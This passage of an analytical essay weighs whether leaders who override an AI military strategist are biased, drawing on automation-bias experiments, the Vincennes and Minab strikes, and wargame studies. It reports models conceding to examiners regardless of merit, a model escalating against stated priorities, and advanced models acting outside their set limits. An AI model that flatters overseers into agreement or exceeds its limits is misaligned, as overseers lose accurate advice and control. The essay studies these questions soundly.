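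Even when people do reject a machine's advice, this is algorithm aversion only if they would accept the same advice more readily from a human. Cadets changed their answers about equally often after advice from an AI and from a human analyst, and members of the public changed theirs slightly more often for the AI. If they had distrusted machines in particular, they should have changed their answers less often for the AI. Confidence in their first answers fits these rates better, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate such confidence from distrust.

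It is also doubtful that participants should have followed the advice more often. Advice that is right half the time on a question with two answers contains no information, so a participant who ignored all of it would have lost nothing on average. Participants had no way to know this, but in the easier rounds they could check the picture themselves, and a cadet who had scored four out of five in practice had good reason to trust what they saw. The third hypothesis therefore remains open, and the experiment gives little reason to think cadets are averse to algorithms.

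### When people know a little about AI

The public sample came from a larger study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), in which Horowitz and Kahn ran the same experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China, Russia and Japan.

The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. The results roughly fit that pattern. With other factors held constant, the chance that someone would change their answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25% for those with a moderate amount, and fell to 16% for those with the most. The fall is less certain than the rise because three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31 on the 0 to 1 scale of AI background, so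 the estimates for higher scores are based on relatively few people.

As with overrides, the rate of switching does not show whether people were right to switch. Horowitz and Kahn looked at people who had done badly during practice and who changed their minds because of an AI. Among those with the least background in AI, only about half of the changes were improvements, as would be expected from random switching, compared with nearly 70% among those with the most. Familiarity with AI may therefore help people decide when to follow it.

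The study also contains a hint of real algorithm aversion. People with a perfect practice score changed their answers about 24% of the time when the advice came from an extensively tested human analyst, but only about 20% of the time when it came from an AI with the same description. When the adviser was still being tested, participants in general preferred the AI. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect a partly trained analyst to make human mistakes and consider even an unfinished AI less risky.

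The researchers justified using the public in place of military personnel by arguing that fairly junior staff identify aircraft, and that there was no reason to expect the two groups to differ on this task. The later results for West Point cadets count against the assumption that the groups would not differ. If officer cadets differ from students of the same age, a head of government with decades in politics may differ from both.

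Surveys of military personnel offer some help, but they measure opinions about AI more than its use. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow on American cadets and by Lushenko on the US military, which they summarise as showing that some military groups trust AI in principle but are conservative about how forces should use and supervise it. The West Point cadets gave similar answers. They were more excited about AI than the public and more likely to see benefits in it, but also more likely to call it dangerous. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. An officer who shares the cadets' view might be slow to accept an AI strategist even if its record were better than the staff's.

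### The *Vincennes* and the Patriot batteries

Kahn and colleagues argue that rejecting a machine can be as deadly as trusting one. They cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, in July 1988, killing everyone on board. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

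For this claim they cite an earlier report that Kahn co-wrote, not the official US investigation, so readers should treat it as their interpretation. What the case shows depends on what "identified" means. If Aegis presented the conclusion that the aircraft was an airliner, the crew overrode a correct recommendation. If it displayed accurate readings of the aircraft's movements and signals, and the crew misread or misreported them, the crew failed to use good evidence but did not reject any advice. Better instruments and clearer displays might prevent the second kind of failure, but more trust in the machine's conclusions would not.

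Even if the first description is accurate, the case would show algorithm aversion only if the crew would have believed a human lookout who said the same thing. People who already think they are under attack may dismiss any evidence that they are not, whether it comes from a person or a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents of the opposite kind, which together killed three people in 2003. Failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems, which are meant to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, contributed to both accidents, as did human errors. An automated aid made the first mistake, and the organisation's normal practice was to rely on the automatic settings.

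That practice makes it harder to claim that the operators were biased. In their later paper, Kahn and colleagues distinguish between an operator who trusts a machine too much and an organisation whose procedures tell operators to trust it. An operator who follows such a procedure may make the same fatal mistake without any personal bias towards machines. Training that operator would help little, because the fault lies with whoever wrote the procedure.

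### How a school became a target

The same difficulty arises in a more recent case. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The most detailed account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports that two missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead.

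The error began years before anyone selected the target. The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Military Times, the school was walled off from the compound sometime between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground, and the school had its own website. But American records still classified the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

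Bloomberg reported, and the Los Angeles Times repeats, that an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them. The analyst's remarks went into a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used for targeting.

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They prepared with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines more than 150 kinds of data and helps commanders plan and coordinate operations. Military Times reports that Maven uses Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to rank targets by strategic importance. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, but with Maven much of that work took several minutes. The school site had an outdated classification in the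 system, which listed it as a recommended target for the first day.

Officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry told reporters that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that conducted the attack, had relied too much on Maven's AI. Some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

There were also fewer people left to catch the mistake. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams that work to prevent civilian harm, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the school site before the strike. Such a review was usual but not required, and the officials could not say whether it would have caught the mistake.

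This account comes mainly from anonymous officials, and the Pentagon has not published the findings they describe. If it is accurate, Minab is a case of people following wrong advice, one of the four outcomes in the earlier table. Unlike in most experiments, nobody is reported to have disagreed with the advice by arguing for leaving the school off the list, so there was no occasion for an override. The 2019 note could have created one if it had reached the people choosing targets.

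Researchers divide automation bias into errors of commission, in which a person acts on a machine's bad advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. Staff who approved the site because Maven recommended it made an error of commission, while staff who assumed the data were sound because Maven gave no warning made an error of omission. The West Point experiment could measure only errors of commission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants never had to notice a problem without a prompt. Its encouraging result is therefore of little use in judging the errors of omission that some of Central Command's staff reportedly made.

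We also do not know how much difference the AI made. Human planners using the same outdated record could have chosen the same building. Heavy reliance on Maven mattered only if a slower process, with more people reviewing each target, would have found the error.

### The dispute over blame for Minab

Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because people had given Maven outdated information. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian company that makes partly autonomous drones, had a similar view, although he had no inside knowledge of the strike. Military Times reported both opinions.

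This view is compatible with the finding that staff relied too heavily on AI. People decide how far to trust a machine, so the officials who blame humans and those who describe over-reliance may be describing the same failure at different stages. The reported evidence gives some reason to correct the records, change how staff use Maven and slow down the approval of targets.

Palantir denied responsibility for the data and for finding deficiencies in the intelligence, and said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told reporters that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users often come to expect more of such tools than the contracts promise. According to another anonymous source, Palantir enabled Maven after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests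 that the check was technically possible, but does not prove that the company had a duty to add it earlier.

Evidence from outside Minab also suggests that humans should have double-checked Maven. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. If those figures still held, an officer would usually have done better to believe an analyst's reading of an image over Maven's when the two disagreed. The figures do not explain the school strike, however, since no report suggests that Maven misread a picture of the school.

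In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had checked it. In November, Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, introduced eight articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One accused him of ignoring laws that require US forces to minimise civilian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *What are the impeachment articles facing Pete Hegseth?* (2026). Hegseth denied wrongdoing, and House Republicans blocked the measure, according to CBS News' *Why did Hegseth face an impeachment push?* (2026).

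A UN fact-finding mission blamed the United States as a state. It said that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this "went beyond negligence". According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, though its report is not binding. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that a White House spokeswoman said in response that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The administration had at first tried to blame Iran for the strike, but weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

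Many of these parties have an interest in where the blame goes. Palantir wants to keep selling Maven, the administration wants to avoid responsibility, and Democrats were facing the administration's party in an election. The Pentagon's report would help settle some of the dispute, but in October its officials planned to withhold it until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. On 22 November the Russian news site 72news.ru, in *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), wrote that the causes of the strike were still not public.

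Hardly anyone in the public argument so far has treated the machine as the main culprit, which fits psychologists' finding that many people are reluctant to blame a machine when humans approved its output. Under Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", most of the blame would fall on the operators closest to the system, but it has fallen mainly on Hegseth, the Pentagon and the United States. This may change if the inquiry names junior staff. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former intelligence director at Central Command, thinks responsibility will always rest with a commander somewhere, and never with a machine or a software engineer.

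Malle's strike experiments asked people to judge one agent who either launched a missile or held back. In the Minab case, the officials describe many small decisions by different people over about a decade, and it is not obvious who had both the relevant facts and the ability to say no. An AI strategist's advice would also depend on data and choices from many people, so if it failed, an inquiry could be just as hard to resolve.

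### From identifying targets to choosing a strategy

The *Vincennes* and Minab cases both involved a misidentified target. The aircraft was an airliner and the building was a school, so a correct answer existed before anyone fired. Neither case involved strategic advice. A recommendation to attack in the spring or to offer a ceasefire has no correct answer in advance, because its success depends on how the adversary responds.

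The *Vincennes* crew had to act under extreme stress, and the staff before the Iran campaign had to approve targets quickly. A head of government weighing two plans may have days to ask questions, compare sources and look for missing facts. Having more time should make both careless trust and panicked rejection less likely, although a crisis can take that time away.

At Minab, people made the important strategic choice. The administration decided to open the war with an overwhelming assault, which created the rush in which staff relied on Maven, and Maven made that pace possible. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an American army corps used Maven with twenty people and matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. Smaller staffs appeal to commanders, but they also leave fewer people who might recognise a school.

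The same could happen to a general staff. If a government with an AI strategist let its human planning staff shrink, the leader would hear fewer objections, and the remaining planners would have less time to investigate them. The override rate might then be low only because nobody was left to disagree. This is an inference from targeting to strategy, and it assumes that governments would make similar cuts to their planning staffs.

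A machine's good record could add to the danger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. If this carries over to strategic command, the staff might check the AI strategist's plans least carefully after a long run of successes. A failure like the one at the garrison could usefully make them more careful, even if they also judged the machine somewhat too harshly.

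Governments have so far paid more attention to excessive trust in machines than to excessive distrust. A declaration on military AI that nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024 calls for training to reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues attribute this emphasis partly to the kinds of errors AI makes, which often look plausible, and partly to people's tendency to blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. They think algorithm aversion can do as much damage. Famous disasters cannot show which problem is more common in war, because correct advice that soldiers followed and bad advice that they rejected rarely make the news. To find out, armed forces would have to record disagreements between soldiers and machines regardless of how they ended.

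## Whether a leader who overrides an AI strategist would be biased

Until armed forces keep such records, anyone who predicts that leaders will wrongly reject an AI strategist has to argue from other evidence. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The AI strategist gives better advice than the human staff.
2. People often reject better machines for poor reasons.
3. Leaders are people, and they have more to fear from blame than most.
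4. So most of a leader's overrides will come from bias, and they will cost lives.

The conclusion claims that overrides do harm and that they are biased, and these claims need different support. In the earlier invented record, the machine was right in 20 of 30 disagreements. A leader with no bias against machines who settled each disagreement by tossing a coin would override the machine about 15 times, and about 10 of those overrides would reject the better plan. If the AI strategist really is better, and the leader cannot tell its good plans from its bad ones, overrides will cause more deaths than they prevent, whatever the leader's motives. Showing that the overrides are also biased requires evidence about why leaders override.

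### What would show that an AI is the better strategist

The opening case assumes that the AI strategist is better than the staff, but a real leader would need evidence of this. Such evidence is hard to get because wars are few, differ from one another and can't be rerun. Slides on wartime leaders from the National Academies describe a dataset of 85 wars and 396 leaders, while the study of bail judges in a single city had 37,855 cases.

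Forecasts are the easiest part of strategy to score. Before each operation, the AI and the staff could both write down whether the adversary will reinforce a garrison by a certain date, and someone could check later. But a short record is weak evidence of which forecasts better. If the AI has been right in 12 of 20 disagreements, luck is a plausible explanation, because the AI would do at least that well about 25% of the time if it and the staff were equally good forecasters. For 60 of 100, the chance is about 3%. Two years of small operations might produce 20 such disagreements but probably not 100.

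An AI that forecasts well may still plan badly, so its plans need testing too. Wargames are useful for this because, unlike wars, they can be repeated. A convincing test would randomly assign teams to use either the AI's plans or the staff's, and have both play against skilled human opponents who could learn from earlier rounds. But people write the rules that decide who wins a wargame, and a system could learn to win under those rules without understanding war. Past wars can't replace wargames as a test, because an AI may have read how they ended.

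A defender of the AI strategist can reply that no general would pass these tests either. Countries appoint chiefs of staff who have fought one or two wars, or none, so a leader who demands proof only from the machine applies a double standard. This is a good reply, but the two cases still differ because people have centuries of experience of how generals go wrong and hardly any of how an AI strategist would.

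### What recent tests have found

The best results for AI come from US Air Force exercises in 2025. In one called DASH-2, human staff and AI tools planned how to strike a set of targets with the aircraft and weapons they were given. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the humans produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, though not all of the AI's plans would have worked. The AI did better in the next exercise, DASH-3. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the Air Force's own account of the initial results, reports that 97% of the best AI tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans.

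That comparison favours the machines, because the 97% is for the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48% seems to describe the human planners in general. Breaking Defense (2026) reports only that at least one of the algorithms made fewer errors than the humans. The problems were also tactical, such as moving aircraft to another base, and the organisers had to add the effects of weather by hand. A leader choosing between two strategies will usually have two viable plans and need to know which is better.

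In another test, closer to strategy, eight faculty members at the US Army War College, which educates senior officers, gave four commercial AI models the college's oral examination in early 2026. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four passed, and that six of the eight examiners rated the models' overall performance as average or better compared with graduating students. The examiners knew they were grading an AI, which may have affected their marks. The examination tests understanding of strategic ideas, and Boyce and colleagues state that it did not test independent decisions with high stakes.

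The models tended to give way when challenged. When an examiner pointed out a planning error, Claude, Anthropic's model, replied, "Of course. You're right." A leader who argued with an AI strategist like this would soon get it to agree, whether or not its first plan was better, so no override would appear in the records.

A strategist faces opponents who are also planning. The strongest reason to think AI could be better at this than humans is that specialised systems have beaten the best humans at adversarial games such as Go and poker. General-purpose language models have had mixed results. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) found that recent Gemini and GPT models won more often than humans against simple programs that followed a fixed pattern, mainly because they detected the pattern sooner. Both humans and models usually won less often against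 programs that adapted.

In *Not Yet* (2026), humans did better than language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide a limited force among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. The most successful human entries placed strong forces on five battlefields and weaker forces on four others. The models tended to concentrate their forces more and to follow obvious number patterns.

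Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. With no deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 won all six of its games and GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games. With a deadline, Claude won two of six and GPT-5.2 won six of eight. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not fully explain the change. Still, someone who chose an adviser based on the games without a deadline would have chosen the wrong one for the games with a deadline. No humans played, so the results do not show how either model compares with a human leader. A critique in War on the Rocks (2026) argues that games between models reveal little about nuclear conflict under human control.

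An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play through a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Three GPT models played the same game separately. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The study measured how well the models imitated experts, because its designers built the game to have no best action and told the models to imitate a team of people. The results therefore don't show that the models were worse strategists, or that they got worse with each version. The models were poor at imitating individuals, since describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did.

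Armed forces may have better systems than these. Park, Shim and Kim (2026) note in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* that secrecy makes it difficult to judge how mature military planning systems are. The public evidence supports the claim that an AI can produce sound tactical plans quickly and discuss strategy like a capable officer. It does not yet show that any AI gives better strategic advice than a general staff, so a leader who doubted that today would not be showing bias.

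### Why a good plan can look like a mistake

If an AI strategist is better than the staff, some of its best plans will still look wrong to them, because it could hardly outperform them by proposing only what they would have thought of.

The best-known example comes from a five-game Go match in March 2016 between AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program, and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unconventional that professional commentators first took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, so he has a reason to present the move favorably, but AlphaGo did win the game.

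A committee of professional players with the power to veto AlphaGo's moves would probably have wrongly vetoed move 37. But two games later, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), Lee played a brilliant 78th move, AlphaGo replied with a real mistake, and Lee won. Vetoing that reply would have helped. Early in the fifth game, AlphaGo made another move that looked like a mistake, and even after AlphaGo had won, Google could not say whether the move was an error or a good new idea.

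A plan's strangeness is evidence against it only to the extent that bad plans look strange more often than good ones. It is weaker evidence when the planner has a long record of strange plans that worked. AlphaGo had played hundreds of thousands of games against itself under the same rules, but an AI strategist would have no comparable record in war.

A game of Go also settled the question within a few hours, and a wrong guess meant losing one game. A leader may have to judge a strange plan before thousands of people risk their lives on it. The leader can at least ask the AI strategist what has to be true for the plan to work and what the staff should see in the first week if it is working. If the AI gives specific answers that intelligence officers can check, those answers are a better basis for judging the plan than how odd it looks.

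### Whether people reject better machines for poor reasons

The strongest evidence comes from professionals at work, such as the bail judges described earlier. Most of them did worse than the algorithm, and some overreacted to a single shocking case. A leader who gave up on the AI strategist because of the garrison alone would make much the same mistake.

Other evidence points against such a bias. People who have not seen a machine fail often prefer it to a human, and Kahn and colleagues found that cadets listened to an AI about as readily as to a human analyst.

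People often reject better machines for poor reasons, but the argument holds only if one particular leader also has poor reasons for most overrides. That leader may have more time, more advisers and more secret information than a judge in a bail hearing. The judges' record is a reason to suspect a leader's override before we know anything else about it, but it should count for less once we know how the leader reached the decision.

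### What leaders have to fear

Leaders have unusual reasons to fear blame. Croco (2011), in *The Decider's Dilemma*, calls a leader "culpable" if they were in charge when a war began, or if they took over during it and had political ties to a culpable predecessor. She found that domestic audiences were willing to punish culpable leaders who lost, and that culpable leaders were more likely than other leaders to get favourable results. According to *War outcomes and leader tenure*, a war's outcome affects how long culpable leaders stay in power if their country's institutions allow their removal.

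But this is blame for losing, regardless of whose advice the leader took. If the public would punish a defeat equally whether the leader followed the AI or overrode it, then in the earlier model of blame the leader should pick the plan that is more likely to succeed. A leader who would lose office after a defeat therefore has a strong reason to listen to a better strategist. Croco's finding that culpable leaders get better results is consistent with this, though the reason may instead be that they fight harder or longer.

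Blame would push a leader towards overriding only if it depended on who gave the advice, and research on public opinion suggests that it might. *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force* (Golby, Feaver and Dropp, 2018) found in survey experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews that the views of senior officers can shift what Americans think. In an earlier survey of 5,500 adults by the same researchers, public support for using force abroad fell by 7 percentage points when the military opposed it and rose by 3 points when the military favoured it, according to the think tank CNAS (2013).

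A leader who follows the AI strategist over the chief of staff's objections risks the 7-point loss if those objections become public. Siding with the chief may gain the leader the 3 points. The survey questions were about whether to use force at all, not about choosing between two plans, so these figures are only a rough guide. Still, a chief of staff can resign in protest or tell an inquiry that the leader ignored professional advice.

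Leaders who are losing a war have a different incentive, which is to prolong it in the hope that a late victory will keep them in office. This is called "gambling for resurrection". In *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, Downs and Rocke (1994) modelled the problem of controlling a head of state who knows more than the public about a foreign intervention. Suppose a leader will lose office unless the war is won, and fighting on gives a 20% chance of victory. A leader who cares only about office will fight on, however many soldiers die in the other 80% of cases. In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok argues that this incentive makes wars less likely to end while culpable leaders are in power.

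Whether such a leader overrides the AI strategist depends on what the AI recommends. None of these studies involved AI advice, so applying them to an AI strategist, as the table does, is an inference.

| Situation | What a leader who fears blame is tempted to do |
|---|---|
| The chief of staff publicly opposes the AI strategist's plan | Override it |
| The AI strategist recommends settling a war that the leader started and is losing | Override it |
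| The AI strategist recommends a long-shot offensive in the same war | Follow it, and point to the machine if the offensive fails |
| The AI strategist's advice is certain to become public, and the staff are divided | Follow it |

Fear may distort the generals' advice too. *Rulers and generals* presents a formal model in which leaders judge a general's competence by the results of battles. Generals who expect severe punishment if they lose their command may then ignore information about whether it is a good time to attack. An AI strategist has no command to lose. If the chief of staff's plan is partly meant to protect the chief's career, the leader has less reason to prefer it than the staff's record suggests.

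There is little direct evidence on how the public treats officials who reject an AI's advice. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two preregistered survey experiments, with three representative American samples, about judges who agreed or disagreed with an algorithm. They tested the worry that officials can avoid blame by following an algorithm and will be punished for departing from it. They found no support for the blame effects they had expected in either case. This conflicts with the medical experiments described earlier, in which observers often judged doctors more harshly for wrongly rejecting standard advice than for wrongly accepting it.

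Leaders might still act on a fear of blame even if the public would not blame them, so testing leaders themselves would be more useful. *Public opinion and decisions about military force in democracies* (Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo, 2020) describes an experiment in which members of the Israeli parliament considered a crisis and received randomly varied information about public opinion. Researchers could use the same design to vary whether a plan came from an AI or a general, and whether the public would find out.

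### The case for caution

A leader with no prejudice against machines could have several good reasons to override the AI strategist.

**The conditions may be untested.** The results of Payne's models reversed when the scenarios had deadlines. If the AI strategist's record comes from slow exercises and small operations, an ultimatum that expires tomorrow is a new kind of problem for it, even if the adversary is familiar.

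**The enemy can study the system.** After the third game of the AlphaGo match, one commentator thought Lee had made unusual moves near the end to learn more about the program. After Lee won the fourth, another said that he could now read AlphaGo better. Lee had only a few days. A foreign intelligence service could spend years probing an AI strategist with small provocations, and might even steal a copy to practise against. Generals have habits that an enemy can study too, but a country can replace its generals, and they do not all make the same mistakes. (Lee still lost the fifth game, so studying a system does not guarantee that anyone will beat it.)

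**The AI's aims may not match the leader's.** Payne's models had eight options for making concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and never used any, even when losing. A leader may want to end a war with a compromise that keeps an alliance together. Telling the system about such aims may not be enough. When Lamparth and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the president's three priorities, the lowest of which was to avoid escalating the crisis, it became more likely to fire at Chinese vessels. The other two were to protect American service members and the carrier group, so the model may have been following its orders in a way that few presidents would want.

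In 2026, AI developers also reported that some of their most advanced models had acted outside the limits set for them. This gives a leader some reason to ask whether a system is doing only what its operators intended.

But a leader could cite these reasons in almost every war, since some conditions will always be new, a serious enemy will always study its opponent, and political aims are never fully written down. The leader can do so without checking whether the reason applies, and a reason that could be raised against every recommendation is not evidence that a particular one is wrong.

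Most reasons for caution about an AI strategist also apply to the chief of staff. The staff may never have planned under an ultimatum either, and they may care more about the army's reputation than about the alliance. War on the Rocks has published a list of faults in AI wargame players, including errors stated with confidence and sensitivity to the wording of a prompt, along with the sensible advice to judge them against human players rather than perfection. A reason for caution that counts equally against both plans does not explain why a leader chose the staff's.

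### What to look for in a particular override

The most direct test is to hide who wrote each plan. An aide could present the AI's plan and the staff's plan in the same format, without naming the source of either. A leader who prefers the staff's plan without knowing its source is not showing algorithm aversion. A leader who prefers the AI's plan, then changes their mind on learning where it came from, needs to explain what they learned about the plan from knowing its source. The test fails if the leader can guess the author, which is likely when one of the plans is very unusual.

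Another sign is whether the leader tested their doubts. Someone who worries about deception can have analysts remove the suspect reports and run the system again. Someone who thinks the AI has misunderstood the political aim can state the aim and ask for a new plan. A leader who raised both worries and tested neither may still have been right, but had apparently already made up their mind. This sign is weaker under real time pressure, because even a careful leader would have to skip some checks.

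Knowing what would have changed the leader's mind also helps distinguish caution from bias. A cautious leader can name the evidence needed, such as proof that the fault behind the garrison error does not affect the new plan, and will follow the advice after receiving it. If the leader receives that proof and then raises a new objection, the first objection was probably not the reason for the override.

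The chief of staff will also have made wrong forecasts over the same two years. The leader is applying different standards if they asked what caused those errors and kept listening to the chief of staff, but stopped listening to the AI strategist after the garrison without asking what had gone wrong. The difference could be justified if staff officers learned from their errors and nobody had corrected the machine, but someone would have to check both.

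Fear of blame has different signs. The leader may admit in private that the AI's plan is better, and ask the lawyers how each choice would look to an inquiry. It would also suggest fear of blame if, over several decisions, the leader's overrides followed political risk more closely than military risk, for instance if they rejected every proposal to negotiate and accepted every proposal to attack.

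In the garrison case, suppose the leader had ordered an investigation, which found that the AI strategist had no information about the adversary's reserves. Suppose also that the new plan depends on where those reserves are, and that the staff have a reliable source who knows. Overriding the machine would then be reasonable, even if the leader also dreaded the next inquiry. If the leader had not ordered an investigation and could say only that the machine had been wrong last month, overriding it would look much more like bias, even if the chief of staff's plan succeeded.
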